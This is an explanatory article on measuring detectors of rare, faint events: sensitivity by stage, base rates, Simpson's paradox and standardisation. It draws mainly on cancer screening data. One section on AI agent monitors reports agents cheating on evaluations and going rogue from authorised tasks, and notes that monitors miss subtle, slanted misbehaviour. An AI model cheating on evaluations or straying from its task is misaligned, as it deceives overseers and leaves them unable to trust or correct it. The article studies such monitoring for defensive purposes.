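# Evaluating Detectors of Rare, Weak-Signal Events: Sensitivity by Stage and Measures of Early Detection

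## What a detector of rare events is scored on

A detector of rare events is a test, program or routine inspection that examines many units, nearly all of them harmless, and picks out the few that may need action. The units can be people scanned for tumours, computer log records checked for break-ins, or runs of an AI system checked for misconduct. Many such events are faint at first, when much can still be done about them, and become obvious later, often when less can be done. People build detectors mainly for the faint stage, since an obvious case tends to be noticed anyway.

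The usual measure is sensitivity, the share of true cases that the detector flags. A single figure combines cases of every stage, so it can be high even for a detector that misses many of the early cases it is mainly meant to find. For example, doctors offer regular liver ultrasound to people with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that precedes most liver cancers. A 2018 meta-analysis of 32 studies put the sensitivity of ultrasound at 84% for liver cancers of any stage (95% confidence interval 76–92%) and at 47% for early ones (33–61%), as the Brazilian consensus statement *Prevention, surveillance, and early detection of hepatocellular carcinoma* reports. The two intervals do not overlap. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, which credits the analysis to Tzartzeva and colleagues, notes that the pooled studies followed genuine surveillance patients, so the figures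 did not come from hand-picked images.

More recent evidence is, if anything, worse for ultrasound. Rogers, Derezea and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of surveillance tests for hepatocellular carcinoma in cirrhosis*, pooled 170 studies with 62,643 participants and estimated ultrasound's sensitivity for very early tumours at 34%, no better than that of a common blood test (39%). Contrast-enhanced MRI reached 70% at that stage and 90% for advanced tumours. The team rated 167 of the 170 studies at high risk of bias, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but their conclusions held when they kept only the studies with better designs. A programme that relies on ultrasound alone probably misses more than half of the tumours that doctors could treat best, which the 84% figure does not show.

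### Scores, alarms and the two-by-two table

Most detectors first give each unit a score, which is higher the more suspicious the unit appears. Someone then sets a threshold, and any unit that scores above it triggers an alarm. Penn State's course text *Diagnostic Tests & Disease Screening Studies* illustrates this with blood sugar. Diabetics generally have higher blood sugar than other people, but the two groups overlap, so a low threshold flags some healthy people, a high one misses some diabetics, and no threshold avoids both errors. The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms the people responding to them can tolerate. An alarm may lead to a biopsy or a call to a security officer. For AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists stopping the run, escalating the request and calling in a human as responses.

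With the threshold fixed, every unit falls into one of four cells.

| | True case | Not a case |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **No alarm** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

Sensitivity uses only the left-hand column, and specificity only the right-hand one. Positive predictive value uses only the top row, which is the row that matters to whoever receives the alarms. In machine learning, sensitivity is called recall and positive predictive value is called precision. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, and the false-positive rate (or false-alarm rate) is one minus specificity.

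Penn State describes sensitivity and specificity as characteristics of the test that the population does not affect, but this holds only if any added cases resemble the existing ones. In its worked example, a test's sensitivity stays at 67% and its specificity at 53% when the number of people with the disease rises from 15 in 100 to 30, while its positive predictive value rises from 20% to 38%. The liver studies show how much cases can differ. If 100 of 1,000 cases are early, a detector that flags all 900 advanced cases and none of the early ones has a sensitivity of 90%.

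### What rarity does to alarms

Sensitivity starts from the truth and asks about the alarm. The person who answers the alarm has to reason the other way, and for that the base rate is indispensable: the share of all examined units that are true cases. Write *b* for the base rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. Bayes' theorem then gives

Positive predictive value = (*b* × *Se*) / [*b* × *Se* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *Sp*)]

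The numerator is the share of all units that are cases and set off an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share of all units that are harmless but set off an alarm. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would give the following results on 100,000 units.

| Base rate | Cases | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
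| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

The detector is the same in every row. When 1 unit in 10 is a case, about 91% of alarms are correct; when 1 in 10,000 is, there are about 111 false alarms for each true one. The arithmetic is easier to see in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a unit is a case by *Se* / (1 − *Sp*), here 0.90 / 0.01, or 90, so odds of 1 to 9,999 rise only to about 1 to 111.

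In the bottom row, raising sensitivity to 100% would lift the predictive value only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas raising specificity to 99.9% would lift it to about 8%. The predictive value for early cases is lower than the table suggests, because they are only some of the cases and the detector catches a smaller share of them. If 100 of the 1,000 cases in the middle row are early and the detector flags 30 of them, its overall sensitivity can still be 90%, but fewer than 2% of its 1,890 alarms point to an early case.

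A blood test for bowel cancer shows the effect in real patients. *Liquid Biopsy and Multi‐Cancer Early Detection Tests for Cancer Screening* summarises a study of 22,877 people at average risk, in which the test had a sensitivity of 83.1% and a specificity of 89.6%. Its predictive value for cancer was 3.2%. A further 12.9% of positive results came from people with precancerous lesions, so how well the test is judged to perform depends partly on whether those lesions count as cases.

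One common remedy is to run a second, more expensive test on the units that the first one flagged. In Penn State's example, 500 of 10,000 people have diabetes. A simple blood-sugar test flags 2,250 people, of whom 350 have the disease, so the base rate for the second test is about 16% rather than 5%. A glucose tolerance test on those 2,250 gives 505 positives, of which 315 are correct. Predictive value rises from 16% to 62%, but sensitivity falls from 70% to 63% because a case now has to test positive on both.

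*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is an early statement of the argument as it applies to computer monitoring. A fuller journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is. Intrusion detection is the automated search of computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that each day writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 relevant records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

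At that base rate, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, the share of true alarms drops to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the security officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise intrusions does. Several detectors in the published evaluations he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

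He acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate in this argument, and he had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied instead on research on operators of power stations and mills, which suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also conceded that his model treats all intrusions as equally easy to detect, a simplification also present when sensitivity is reported as a single figure. The core of the argument requires only that events be rare, and it has held up. Two decades later Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found the fallacy still in effect and saw little understanding in the field of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

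### Cancer screening and monitors of AI agents

Much of the best evidence on early detection comes from cancer screening, because doctors record a stage for most tumours. A screening programme tests people who have no symptoms, usually at set intervals, to find disease while treatment is more effective than it would be later. The window for doing this opens when the disease becomes detectable and closes when symptoms bring the patient to a doctor. Doctors grade most solid cancers from stage I, small and confined to the organ where the tumour began, to stage IV, which has spread to distant parts of the body. The review *Precision Oncology* reports that one-year survival in Britain from 2013 to 2017 was 97.7% for stage I bowel cancer and 43.9% for stage IV, and 87.7% and 19.3% for the same stages of lung cancer. Part of such a gap can arise merely because survival is counted from an earlier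 diagnosis, so the figures alone do not prove that screening saves lives, but they do explain why health services want to find cancers early. In 2019 Britain's National Health Service set out to raise the share of cancers that its doctors diagnose at stage I or II, but by 2022 that share had risen only from 53.4% to 54.8%, according to the trial protocol *Multicancer early detection in a cohort of patients*.

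False positives matter a great deal in screening because nearly everyone tested is healthy. In *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*, a 2001 guide to developing screening tests, Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues warned that even a small false-positive rate sends many people through costly and stressful follow-up. They also wrote that a test that finds early-stage cancer is worth more than one that finds only late-stage cancer.

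Monitors of AI agents are a much newer kind of detector. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using tools, and the record of one run is called its trajectory. A monitor reads the trajectory and flags suspect runs. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions and to label both whole runs and single actions as cheating or not. AISI estimated the model's miss rate on cheating that people had found by hand, and it treats the model's counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some instances. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the monitor receives a task and an AI system's solution and answers yes or no. In one variant, it also quotes the record as evidence.

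Other monitors apply a probe, a small classifier, to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to its output. Probes take little compute, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends them as a first filter that passes suspect cases on for more compute-intensive analysis, like the blood-sugar test before the glucose tolerance test. Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

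Language-model monitors have problems similar to those of liver ultrasound. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors and found that open safety violations were the easiest misbehaviour to catch. Miss rates stayed high for answers that a model had slanted to fit a cue in the prompt, a fault that tends to be spread across the text rather than confined to one line. Subtle misbehaviour is not necessarily early misbehaviour, but both give a detector a weak signal.

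A detector can have high sensitivity and still flag events at the wrong time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that compares an agent's steps with 847 fixed text patterns. The monitor flagged 86% of the runs in which the agent went rogue, meaning it departed from its authorised task in a harmful or risky way. Only 23% of those flags came at the step where the agent departed or within the next three steps, about what random timing would achieve. Most of the others came too early, on harmless code. The monitor also flagged 78% of clean runs. At a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in the study's larger test set, its predictive value would be about 9%, compared with 60% for a language-model monitor with 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity. If only 1 in 10,000 runs were rogue, fewer than two in every thousand alarms from even the better monitor would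 be true, by the formula above.

Splitting the left-hand column of the two-by-two table by stage shows how many of the early cases a detector catches. Measuring how soon the alarm comes requires knowing when each event began, which the table does not record. To find out whether catching early cases prevents advanced ones, researchers have to compare a group that had the detector with a similar group that did not, as the NHS-Galleri trial of a blood test for many cancers set out to do.

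## Stages of an event and the effect of case mix

The stage of an event is how far it has developed, from early and faint to advanced and obvious. To calculate sensitivity for each stage, researchers need a rule for sorting cases into stages. At least four rules are possible, and the choice can strongly affect the results.

### Four ways to sort cases

The most familiar way to define stages is by physical extent, as in cancer stages I to IV. A security team could similarly stage an intrusion by the number of computers the intruder controls. Evaluators can usually measure extent without using the detector, which is a great advantage.

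Researchers can also sort cases by the time left before recognition, meaning how long each would have gone unnoticed without the detector. A tumour that would cause symptoms in two years then counts as earlier than one that would cause them next month, whatever their sizes. Researchers have to estimate this time because nobody can observe it once the detector has caught a case and doctors have treated it.

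Sorting events by severity means sorting them by what would happen if nobody acted. *Can Circulating Tumor DNA Support a Successful Screening Test* (Pons-Belda, Fernandez-Uriarte and Diamandis, 2021) gives published estimates of the chance that a small breast tumour will progress: about 50% at a diameter of 10 mm, 6% at 5 mm and 0.05% at about 1 mm. A programme that sorts by severity might reasonably decide not to look for the smallest tumours.

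The remaining rule is strength of signal, or how much evidence the event leaves in the data the detector reads. Some blood tests for cancer look for DNA that dying tumour cells shed into the blood. Pons-Belda and colleagues assumed that the amount is proportional to the tumour's volume, so that halving the diameter cuts the signal to an eighth. By their calculation, a tumour 27 mm across supplies about one in 1,000 of the DNA molecules circulating in the blood, and a 5 mm tumour about one in 160,000. With a 12.5 mm tumour, an ordinary 10 ml blood sample would contain on average only 0.6 of a complete cancer genome, and they concluded that diagnosis becomes impossible at about that size. That conclusion seems too strong, because tumour DNA circulates in fragments, and a sample with less than one whole genome can still include some that reveal the cancer. A steep loss of signal at small sizes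 is still very plausible.

The four rules often agree, since a larger tumour tends to shed more DNA and do more harm. But a serious event can leave a weak signal. In a review of what affects the amount of tumour DNA in the blood, Dias, Liu and colleagues (2025, *A Bayesian approach to sharing information on sensitivity*) note that brain tumours may release little because of the blood-brain barrier, and that kidney cancers may lose some of theirs through the urine. In the data they used, a blood test flagged 12 of 22 stage IV kidney cancers (55%) and 12 of 19 stage I head and neck cancers (63%). The kidney cancers were far more advanced in extent but, if anything, harder for this test to detect. Similarly, an intruder who copies an administrator's password may leave a single line in a computer log, while a harmless automated scan fills pages.

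Researchers need to identify subtle cases by something they can establish without the output of any detector under comparison. If they define subtle cases as those that existing detectors miss, the result is circular. Suppose detectors A and B each flag 80% of the same 1,000 cases, and their misses are unrelated. If researchers take the 200 cases A misses as their subtle cases, A scores 0% on them by definition, while B flags about 160, or 80%. Starting from B's misses would reverse the scores, although the detectors are equally good. In this example A was equally likely to miss any of the 1,000 cases, so the 200 it missed are a random sample and not necessarily harder to detect than the rest.

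### Overall sensitivity as a weighted average

Once the cases have stages, overall sensitivity follows from the stage-specific figures. Write *w*ₛ for the share of cases at stage *s*, and *Se*ₛ for the sensitivity at that stage. Then

Overall sensitivity = Σ *w*ₛ × *Se*ₛ

where the sum runs over all stages and the shares add up to 1. The formula is simply a count of flagged cases, stage by stage, divided by the number of all cases. It separates what the detector does (*Se*ₛ) from whom the researchers happened to test (*w*ₛ).

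Unusually full figures are available for the Galleri test, made by the American company GRAIL. The test checks DNA fragments in the blood for chemical marks that suggest cancer, and it covers more than 50 cancer types. Its largest accuracy study is CCGA3, the third part of the Circulating Cell-free Genome Atlas. This was a case-control study, meaning that it recruited people already known to have cancer (2,823) and a separate group without it (1,254). The table combines the CCGA3 counts from Dias and colleagues with the stages of cancers in American women aged 50–79, from Chang, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Leveling the Playing Field When Comparing Multi-Cancer Early Detection (MCED) Tests*.

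| Stage | Cases in CCGA3 | Flagged | Sensitivity | Share of staged cases, CCGA3 | Share of cases, US women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 849 | 143 | 16.8% | 31.0% | 55.1% |
| II | 703 | 284 | 40.4% | 25.7% | 12.6% |
| III | 566 | 436 | 77.0% | 20.7% | 13.3% |
| IV | 618 | 557 | 90.1% | 22.6% | 19.0% |
| All staged | 2,736 | 1,420 | 51.9% | 100% | 100% |

Another 87 cancers had no recorded stage, mostly because they were blood cancers that doctors do not stage in this way. The test flagged 33 of them. Including these cancers gives the published overall sensitivity of 51.5% (1,453 of 2,823).

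Now keep the sensitivities and swap the shares. With the stage mix of American women, the sum becomes

0.551 × 16.8% + 0.126 × 40.4% + 0.133 × 77.0% + 0.190 × 90.1% = 41.7%

Overall sensitivity has dropped by about ten points, although no test result has changed, because more than half of these women's cancers are at stage I, where the test is weakest, compared with fewer than a third in CCGA3. Sensitivity would be 16.8% in a study with only stage I cases and 90.1% in one with only stage IV cases, so moving 10% of all cases from stage IV to stage I lowers overall sensitivity by 7.3 points.

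### One test, three sensitivities

Two other studies of Galleri produced very different overall figures. *Blood-based tests for multicancer early detection (PATHFINDER)* (2023) tested American adults aged 50 or older who had no signs or symptoms of cancer. *Multi-cancer early detection test in symptomatic patients referred for cancer investigation* (Nicholson, Oke and colleagues, 2023) describes SYMPLIFY, which tested patients in England and Wales whose family doctors had referred them to hospital for urgent investigation.

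| | CCGA3 | PATHFINDER | SYMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | People with diagnosed cancer, and people without | Adults of 50 or older without symptoms | Adults with symptoms that might mean cancer |
| How the cancers came to light | Doctors had diagnosed them before the study | Investigation after a positive test, or other diagnosis during follow-up | Ordinary hospital investigation, without the test result |
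| Cancers | 2,823 | 120 | 368 |
| Sensitivity | 51.5% | 20.8% | 66.3% |

Stage seems to be the smaller part of the explanation for the high sensitivity in SYMPLIFY. In *Diagnostic Implications of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Testing*, Jackson, Virdee and colleagues (2026) followed the same patients through cancer registries for two years and listed 163 cancers at stage I, 85 at stage II, 138 at stage III, 106 at stage IV and 41 of unknown stage. Applying CCGA3's stage-specific sensitivities to the staged cancers gives an overall sensitivity of 53.6%, less than two percentage points above that in CCGA3. The list includes cancers diagnosed long after the blood test, so the original 368 patients may have had a somewhat more advanced mix of stages.

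Cancer type probably matters more. SYMPLIFY recruited from clinics for suspected lung, gynaecological and digestive cancers and for vague symptoms. Bowel and lung cancers therefore made up half of all cases in the two-year data, compared with 22% in CCGA3, while breast and prostate cancers made up 11%, compared with 33%. In CCGA3, Galleri flagged 82% of bowel cancers and 75% of lung cancers but only 31% of breast cancers and 11% of prostate cancers. Excluding breast and prostate cancers from CCGA3 raises its overall sensitivity from 51.5% to 66.3%. The exact match with SYMPLIFY's figure is a coincidence, but the increase shows that two cancer types are enough to produce a gap of that size.

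Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. The original SYMPLIFY analysis used hospital records for up to nine months and found that the test had flagged 244 of 368 patients with cancer. After two years, Jackson and colleagues counted 533 cancers, of which the test had flagged only 289 (54%). Most of the added misses may not be failures of the test. When clinicians reviewed the 115 later cancers in people whose negative results had first looked correct, they judged only 33 to be related to the original symptoms. Some of the others may have been undetectable, or not yet present, when the patient gave blood. Longer follow-up therefore finds more of the cancers that the test missed, but it also counts as misses some cancers that the test could not have found.

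PATHFINDER enrolled people who felt well and sent the test results to their doctors. *The PATHFINDER Study*, which sets out the design, says that doctors would decide on further examinations for people with a positive result. Tumours in people without symptoms are likely to be smaller and to shed less DNA than those that bring patients to hospital. Mammograms and other routine tests also add to the count of missed cancers when they find small tumours that the blood test did not flag.

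Stage mix alone cannot explain a sensitivity as low as 20.8%. If the test had matched its stage-specific sensitivities in CCGA3, fewer than 7% of PATHFINDER's cancers could have been at stage III or IV, even with all the rest at stage I. That is implausible for a first round of screening, which tends to find advanced cancers that have accumulated unnoticed. The test must therefore also have been less sensitive within stages, or to the types of cancer that these people had.

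PATHFINDER 2, a much larger successor, shows how much cancer type can affect sensitivity in screening. In *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test*, Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues (2026) report that the test flagged 173 of the 440 people who received a cancer diagnosis within 12 months, a sensitivity of 39.3%. Of the 267 people it missed, 103 had stage I or II breast or prostate cancer. Sensitivity was 54.9% when breast and prostate cancers were excluded.

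It is less clear why sensitivity in the first PATHFINDER study was about half that in PATHFINDER 2, since both recruited adults aged 50 or older without symptoms. The test flagged only 25 of 120 cancers in the first study, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14–29% for sensitivity. The interval for PATHFINDER 2 is 35–44%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A different mix of cancer types is one possible explanation.

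### Differences within a stage

Comparing results at the same stage removes the effect of stage mix, but the cases can still differ. Stage I can include both a tumour barely visible on a scan and one more than two centimetres across. If shed DNA is proportional to volume, a 25 mm tumour gives about 16 times the signal of a 10 mm one. The larger tumour is also more likely to cause symptoms, so stage I cancers that doctors find through symptoms are not typical of all stage I cancers. A test will tend to have higher sensitivity for them than for the ones screening is meant to catch.

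The Galleri data weakly support this. In SYMPLIFY the test flagged 24.2% of stage I cancers (95% confidence interval 16.0–34.1%), compared with 16.8% in CCGA3 (14.5–19.5%), but the intervals overlap and the two groups had different types of cancer. Pons-Belda and colleagues argued that even the CCGA3 figure overstates the test's sensitivity in screening, because the study enrolled people whose cancers had already come to light. They predicted that the test would miss about nine in ten small tumours in people without symptoms. Doctors also record the stage at diagnosis, which may be months after the blood sample, and this adds another bias.

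A stage-specific sensitivity is an average over cancer types. Of the 703 stage II cases in CCGA3, 243 were prostate cancers, and the test detected only 12 of those 243. Without prostate cancer, sensitivity at stage II would be 59.1% instead of 40.4%. The choice of cancer types can also have a large effect at stage I. The review *DNA methylation biomarkers for early detection of ovarian cancer* (Leow, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis from the same project in which sensitivity at stage I was 39%. That analysis covered only 12 cancer types known for a strong signal, so the figure is weak evidence of sensitivity for ovarian cancer in particular or for stage I cancer in general.

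Epidemiologists call such variation a spectrum effect, meaning that a test's accuracy changes with the range of people who take it. The effect also applies to people without the disease, because they may have other illnesses that resemble it. Galleri's specificity was 99.5% in CCGA3 but 98.4% among SYMPLIFY's symptomatic patients, or about three times as many false alarms per person without cancer. Jackson and colleagues found that 28 of the 79 SYMPLIFY patients whose positive results had seemed false received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Counting those results as correct raises SYMPLIFY's specificity to about 99.0%, still below the figure in CCGA3.

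### A better detector with a lower score

A detector can have higher overall sensitivity than another but lower sensitivity at every stage if the two were tested in different studies. The following example uses two hypothetical detectors, each tested on 1,000 cases.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Early cases flagged | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Advanced cases flagged | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
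| All cases flagged | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

A is better than B at finding both early and advanced cases, but B's overall sensitivity is 27 points higher because its study consisted mostly of advanced cases, which both detectors find easily. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A would have the higher overall sensitivity on any mix of cases shared by both studies, because the stages would then have the same weights for both detectors and A's sensitivity is higher at each stage. With equal numbers of early and advanced cases, for example, A would flag 67.5% and B 60%.

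A developer can benefit from this without cheating, because patients with advanced disease are often easier to recruit. They are already in hospital and their diagnosis is not in doubt. Leow and colleagues report that studies of ovarian cancer tests have often included a large share of stage III and IV patients, and warn that results from such groups may overstate how well a test finds hidden early disease.

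### Direct standardisation

The usual remedy is direct standardisation, which applies each detector's stage-specific results to the same stated population. Researchers choose a target population and find the share of its cases in each category. They then multiply each share by the detector's sensitivity in that category, taken from the accuracy study, and add up the products, as in the reweighting of CCGA3 above.

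Chang and colleagues reweighted Galleri's sensitivity by cancer type, age and sex as well as stage, using American cancer registrations from 2019 among people aged 50–79. The sensitivity fell from 51.5% to 38.5% for women and 44.0% for men. The result for women is lower than the 41.7% from weighting by stage alone, largely because of breast cancer. Stage I breast cancer accounts for 27% of the staged cancers in these women, compared with 10% in CCGA3, and Galleri flagged only 7 of 265 such cases. GRAIL funded this work and employed three of its six authors, who deserve credit for using a method that lowers the headline figure for GRAIL's own product so much.

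The same team also calculated a much higher figure. They argued that a screening test should get more credit for detecting the types of cancer that doctors now tend to find late, since earlier detection helps most with those. So they weighted the sensitivity at each stage by the types of cancer usually found at later stages. Lung cancer then counted for far more, and the overall figure for women rose to 56.7%. The argument is reasonable, but unlike the 38.5%, this figure does not estimate what share of women's cancers the test would flag today.

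The choice of target population can also determine which of two detectors has the higher overall sensitivity, unless one is better at every stage. Suppose detector C flags 50% of early cases and 80% of advanced ones, which is 10 points better than detector A in the table on early cases and 15 points worse on advanced ones. C has the higher overall sensitivity if more than 60% of cases are early, and A does if fewer are. Standardisation applies the same case mix to both detectors, but someone still has to decide which population matters, and readers need the stage-specific figures to check what another choice would do.

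Reweighting corrects only for the categories researchers include. If the stage I lung cancers in the accuracy study were larger than those in the target population, or more of them had caused symptoms, weighting by stage and type would not correct for that difference. Reweighting can also give a lot of weight to a few cases. Stage I melanoma makes up 3.4% of the staged cancers in American women aged 50–79, but CCGA3 contained only two such cases. Chang and colleagues assumed that sensitivity never falls at a later stage, and smoothed the figures where the data showed that it did. For example, the test detected two of six stage I bladder cancers and one of eleven at stage II, so they used a sensitivity of 17.6% for both stages. Dias and colleagues use statistical models to share information between such sparse categories.

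PATHFINDER 2 offers a rough check on the method. Its observed 39.3%, in people without symptoms, is close to the 38.5% and 44.0% that Chang and colleagues had calculated three years earlier from people with known cancer. This agreement is encouraging evidence that results from diagnosed patients can be useful for screening once researchers have adjusted for cancer type and stage, but it is not proof, since errors can cancel out. The participants were healthier than average, some of their cancers were recurrences, and the denominator was every cancer diagnosed within a year. Nabavizadeh and colleagues warn against comparing such a figure directly with sensitivity from a case-control study, and consider standardisation necessary for any valid comparison.

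A more direct way to compare tests is to give them the same samples. *Performance of multiple multi-cancer detection tests using a large independent reference set* (Wood, Pinsky and Novotny, 2026) reports a study in which six companies analysed blood from a common collection, drawn from 549 people with cancer and 413 without. Median sensitivity was 32% for stages I and II and 73% for stages III and IV. The companies had set their thresholds very differently, with specificities from 76.5% to 98.5%. When Wood and colleagues held specificity at 98% for all of them, the medians fell to 19% and 66%. The mix of cancers still differed between companies, because each received mainly the types that its test was designed to find.

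## Why sensitivity to early cases is often misestimated

Standardisation takes the sensitivity at each stage as given and changes only the weights, but the sensitivity for early cases is often wrong. Researchers can count the early cases that a test finds, because a positive result leads to scans and biopsies that establish the stage. They rarely learn at once about the early cases it misses, which are diagnosed months or years later, when the disease may no longer be early. Sorting cases by stage at diagnosis therefore counts many missed early cases as advanced, and omits others because follow-up ended before they were diagnosed. These errors remove only missed cases from the early-stage total, which inflates the estimated sensitivity.

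### How missed cases leave the early denominator

True stage-specific sensitivity depends on the stage at the time of the test:

True early sensitivity = early cases flagged / all cases that were early when tested

A screening programme cannot observe this denominator, since that would require knowing about every hidden tumour. It can count interval cases, which are cases that the test missed and that came to light by other means, usually symptoms, before the next test. The usual estimate is therefore

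Estimated early sensitivity = early cases found by screening / (early cases found by screening + interval cases that were early at diagnosis)

Cases found by screening are diagnosed soon after the test, so the recorded stage is about the same as the stage at the time of the test. An interval case can be diagnosed a year or more after the test.

Consider an invented example in which 100 people have early disease when they take the test.

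| Outcome | People | Place in the early-stage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The test found the disease | 47 | Detected |
| The test missed it, and it surfaced while still early | 11 | Missed |
| The test missed it, and it surfaced at a later stage or after follow-up | 42 | Not counted |

True sensitivity is 47 out of 100, or 47%. The estimate includes only the 11 misses that surfaced while still early, so it is 47 out of 58, or 81%. The split of the 53 misses into 11 and 42 is illustrative, but leaving any misses out of the count raises the estimate. If none of the misses surfaced while still early, even a test that found one early case in 100 would have an estimated sensitivity of 100%.

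If *S* is the true sensitivity and *f* is the share of missed early cases that surface while still early and within follow-up, the estimated sensitivity is *S* / [*S* + (1 − *S*) × *f*]. In the example, *f* is 11/53, or about 21%. With the same *f*, the estimate would be 55% for a test with a true sensitivity of 20%, and 92% for one with a true sensitivity of 70%, so the method overstates sensitivity most for weak tests. It also overstates sensitivity more for tests for fast-growing disease, because *f* is lower when missed cases progress quickly. Two tests with the same true sensitivity can therefore get quite different estimates if they are for different cancers.

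The 42 uncounted cases can also distort the figure for advanced disease. Those that surface at a later stage before the next test are counted as advanced tumours that the test missed, even though they were early when it took place. Interval cases also include some that began after the test, which it could not have found. These lower the sensitivity estimate for whatever stage they have reached when they surface.

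### The error in simulated patients

Pinsky, Lange and Etzioni (2023), in *Estimating stage-specific sensitivity for cancer screening tests*, used simulation to measure the error. They fitted models of how lung and ovarian cancers develop to data from screening studies. Each model included a true sensitivity for early and for late disease, by stage at the time of the test. They then simulated patients from the models and applied the two methods that researchers use with real people. In the prospective method, researchers screen people, follow them and use the formula above. In the retrospective method, researchers start with people who have been diagnosed, test samples they gave within a set period before diagnosis, and sort the cases by stage at diagnosis.

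| Lung cancer | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity in the model | 47% | 63% |
| Prospective estimate | 81% | 62% |
| Stored samples, one-year window | 35% | 57% |
| Stored samples, two-year window | 27% | 49% |

The prospective method made the test look better at finding early cancers than late ones, when in the model the opposite was true. Most simulated patients with a missed early cancer did not reappear as early-stage interval cases. The late-stage estimate was nearly right, probably because missed early cancers that progressed added to the late misses, which offset the missed late cancers that did not surface in time to count.

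Stored samples gave sensitivity estimates that were too low because the samples were taken before diagnosis. A person diagnosed with early-stage cancer in December may have had no detectable cancer when the sample was taken in January, yet a negative result counts as a miss. A person diagnosed with late-stage cancer in December may have had early-stage disease in January, so the late-stage estimate includes some cases that were harder to detect. Both problems get worse as the time between sampling and diagnosis gets longer.

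For ovarian cancer, the prospective estimate of early sensitivity was 84%, but the true figure was 25%. An estimate that high implies only about five early interval cases for every 25 early cancers that screening found. That is plausible, because ovarian cancer is seldom diagnosed early without screening. *Can ovarian cancer screening work?* (Lange, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a British trial in which about 100,000 women had no screening. Doctors found 789 high-grade serous cancers (the most common and most lethal type) in these women, 93 of them (12%) at stage I or II. At a true sensitivity of 25%, screening misses 75 early cancers for every 25 it finds. If 12% of those 75 were diagnosed while still early, there would be nine early interval cases, and the estimate would be 74%. It would be higher if some of the nine were diagnosed after follow-up ended.

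The "true" values of 47% and 25% come from fitted models and may be wrong for real patients. They can still be compared with the estimates, because both come from the same simulated patients. An error in the modeled speed of progression would matter more, since that speed determines how many missed cases change stage. Pinsky and colleagues concluded that neither method is reliable enough without improvement.

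### Slow disease and short intervals

Even when cases aren't divided by stage, the usual formula for sensitivity can be badly wrong. Lange, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Test sensitivity in a prospective cancer screening program*, call its result empirical sensitivity to distinguish it from true sensitivity. *Digging into the math 'behind the screens' of cancer surveillance*, a plain-language account from Fred Hutch, the cancer centre where the work was done, gives an example with 50 cancers among 1,000 people. Screening finds 25, and 15 more surface in the two years before the next screen. The formula leaves out the ten cancers that are still undetected, so it gives an empirical sensitivity of 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, when true sensitivity is 25 out of 50, or 50%.

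How many stay hidden depends on the sojourn time, which is how long a case remains detectable before it would come to light without the test. Lange and her co-authors worked with a model of three states: no disease, hidden disease and diagnosed disease. For a first screen, the relation under such a model is short enough to derive here. Suppose that cancers begin at a steady rate, and that a hidden cancer has the same chance of surfacing next month however long it has been there. Write *S* for true sensitivity and *x* for the time to the next screen divided by the mean sojourn time. Then, for every hidden cancer present at the screen:

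- The screen finds *S*.
- Of the 1 − *S* that it misses, a share 1 − e^(−*x*) surfaces before the next screen.
- Cancers that both begin and surface before the next screen add *x* − (1 − e^(−*x*)).

The three terms add up to *x* + *S* × e^(−*x*), so

Empirical sensitivity = *S* / (*x* + *S* × e^(−*x*))

With one year between screens, the formula gives the following results.

| Mean sojourn time | True sensitivity 30% | True sensitivity 50% | True sensitivity 80% |
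|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15% | 24% | 38% |
| 1 year | 27% | 42% | 62% |
| 2 years | 44% | 62% | 81% |
| 4 years | 62% | 78% | 92% |

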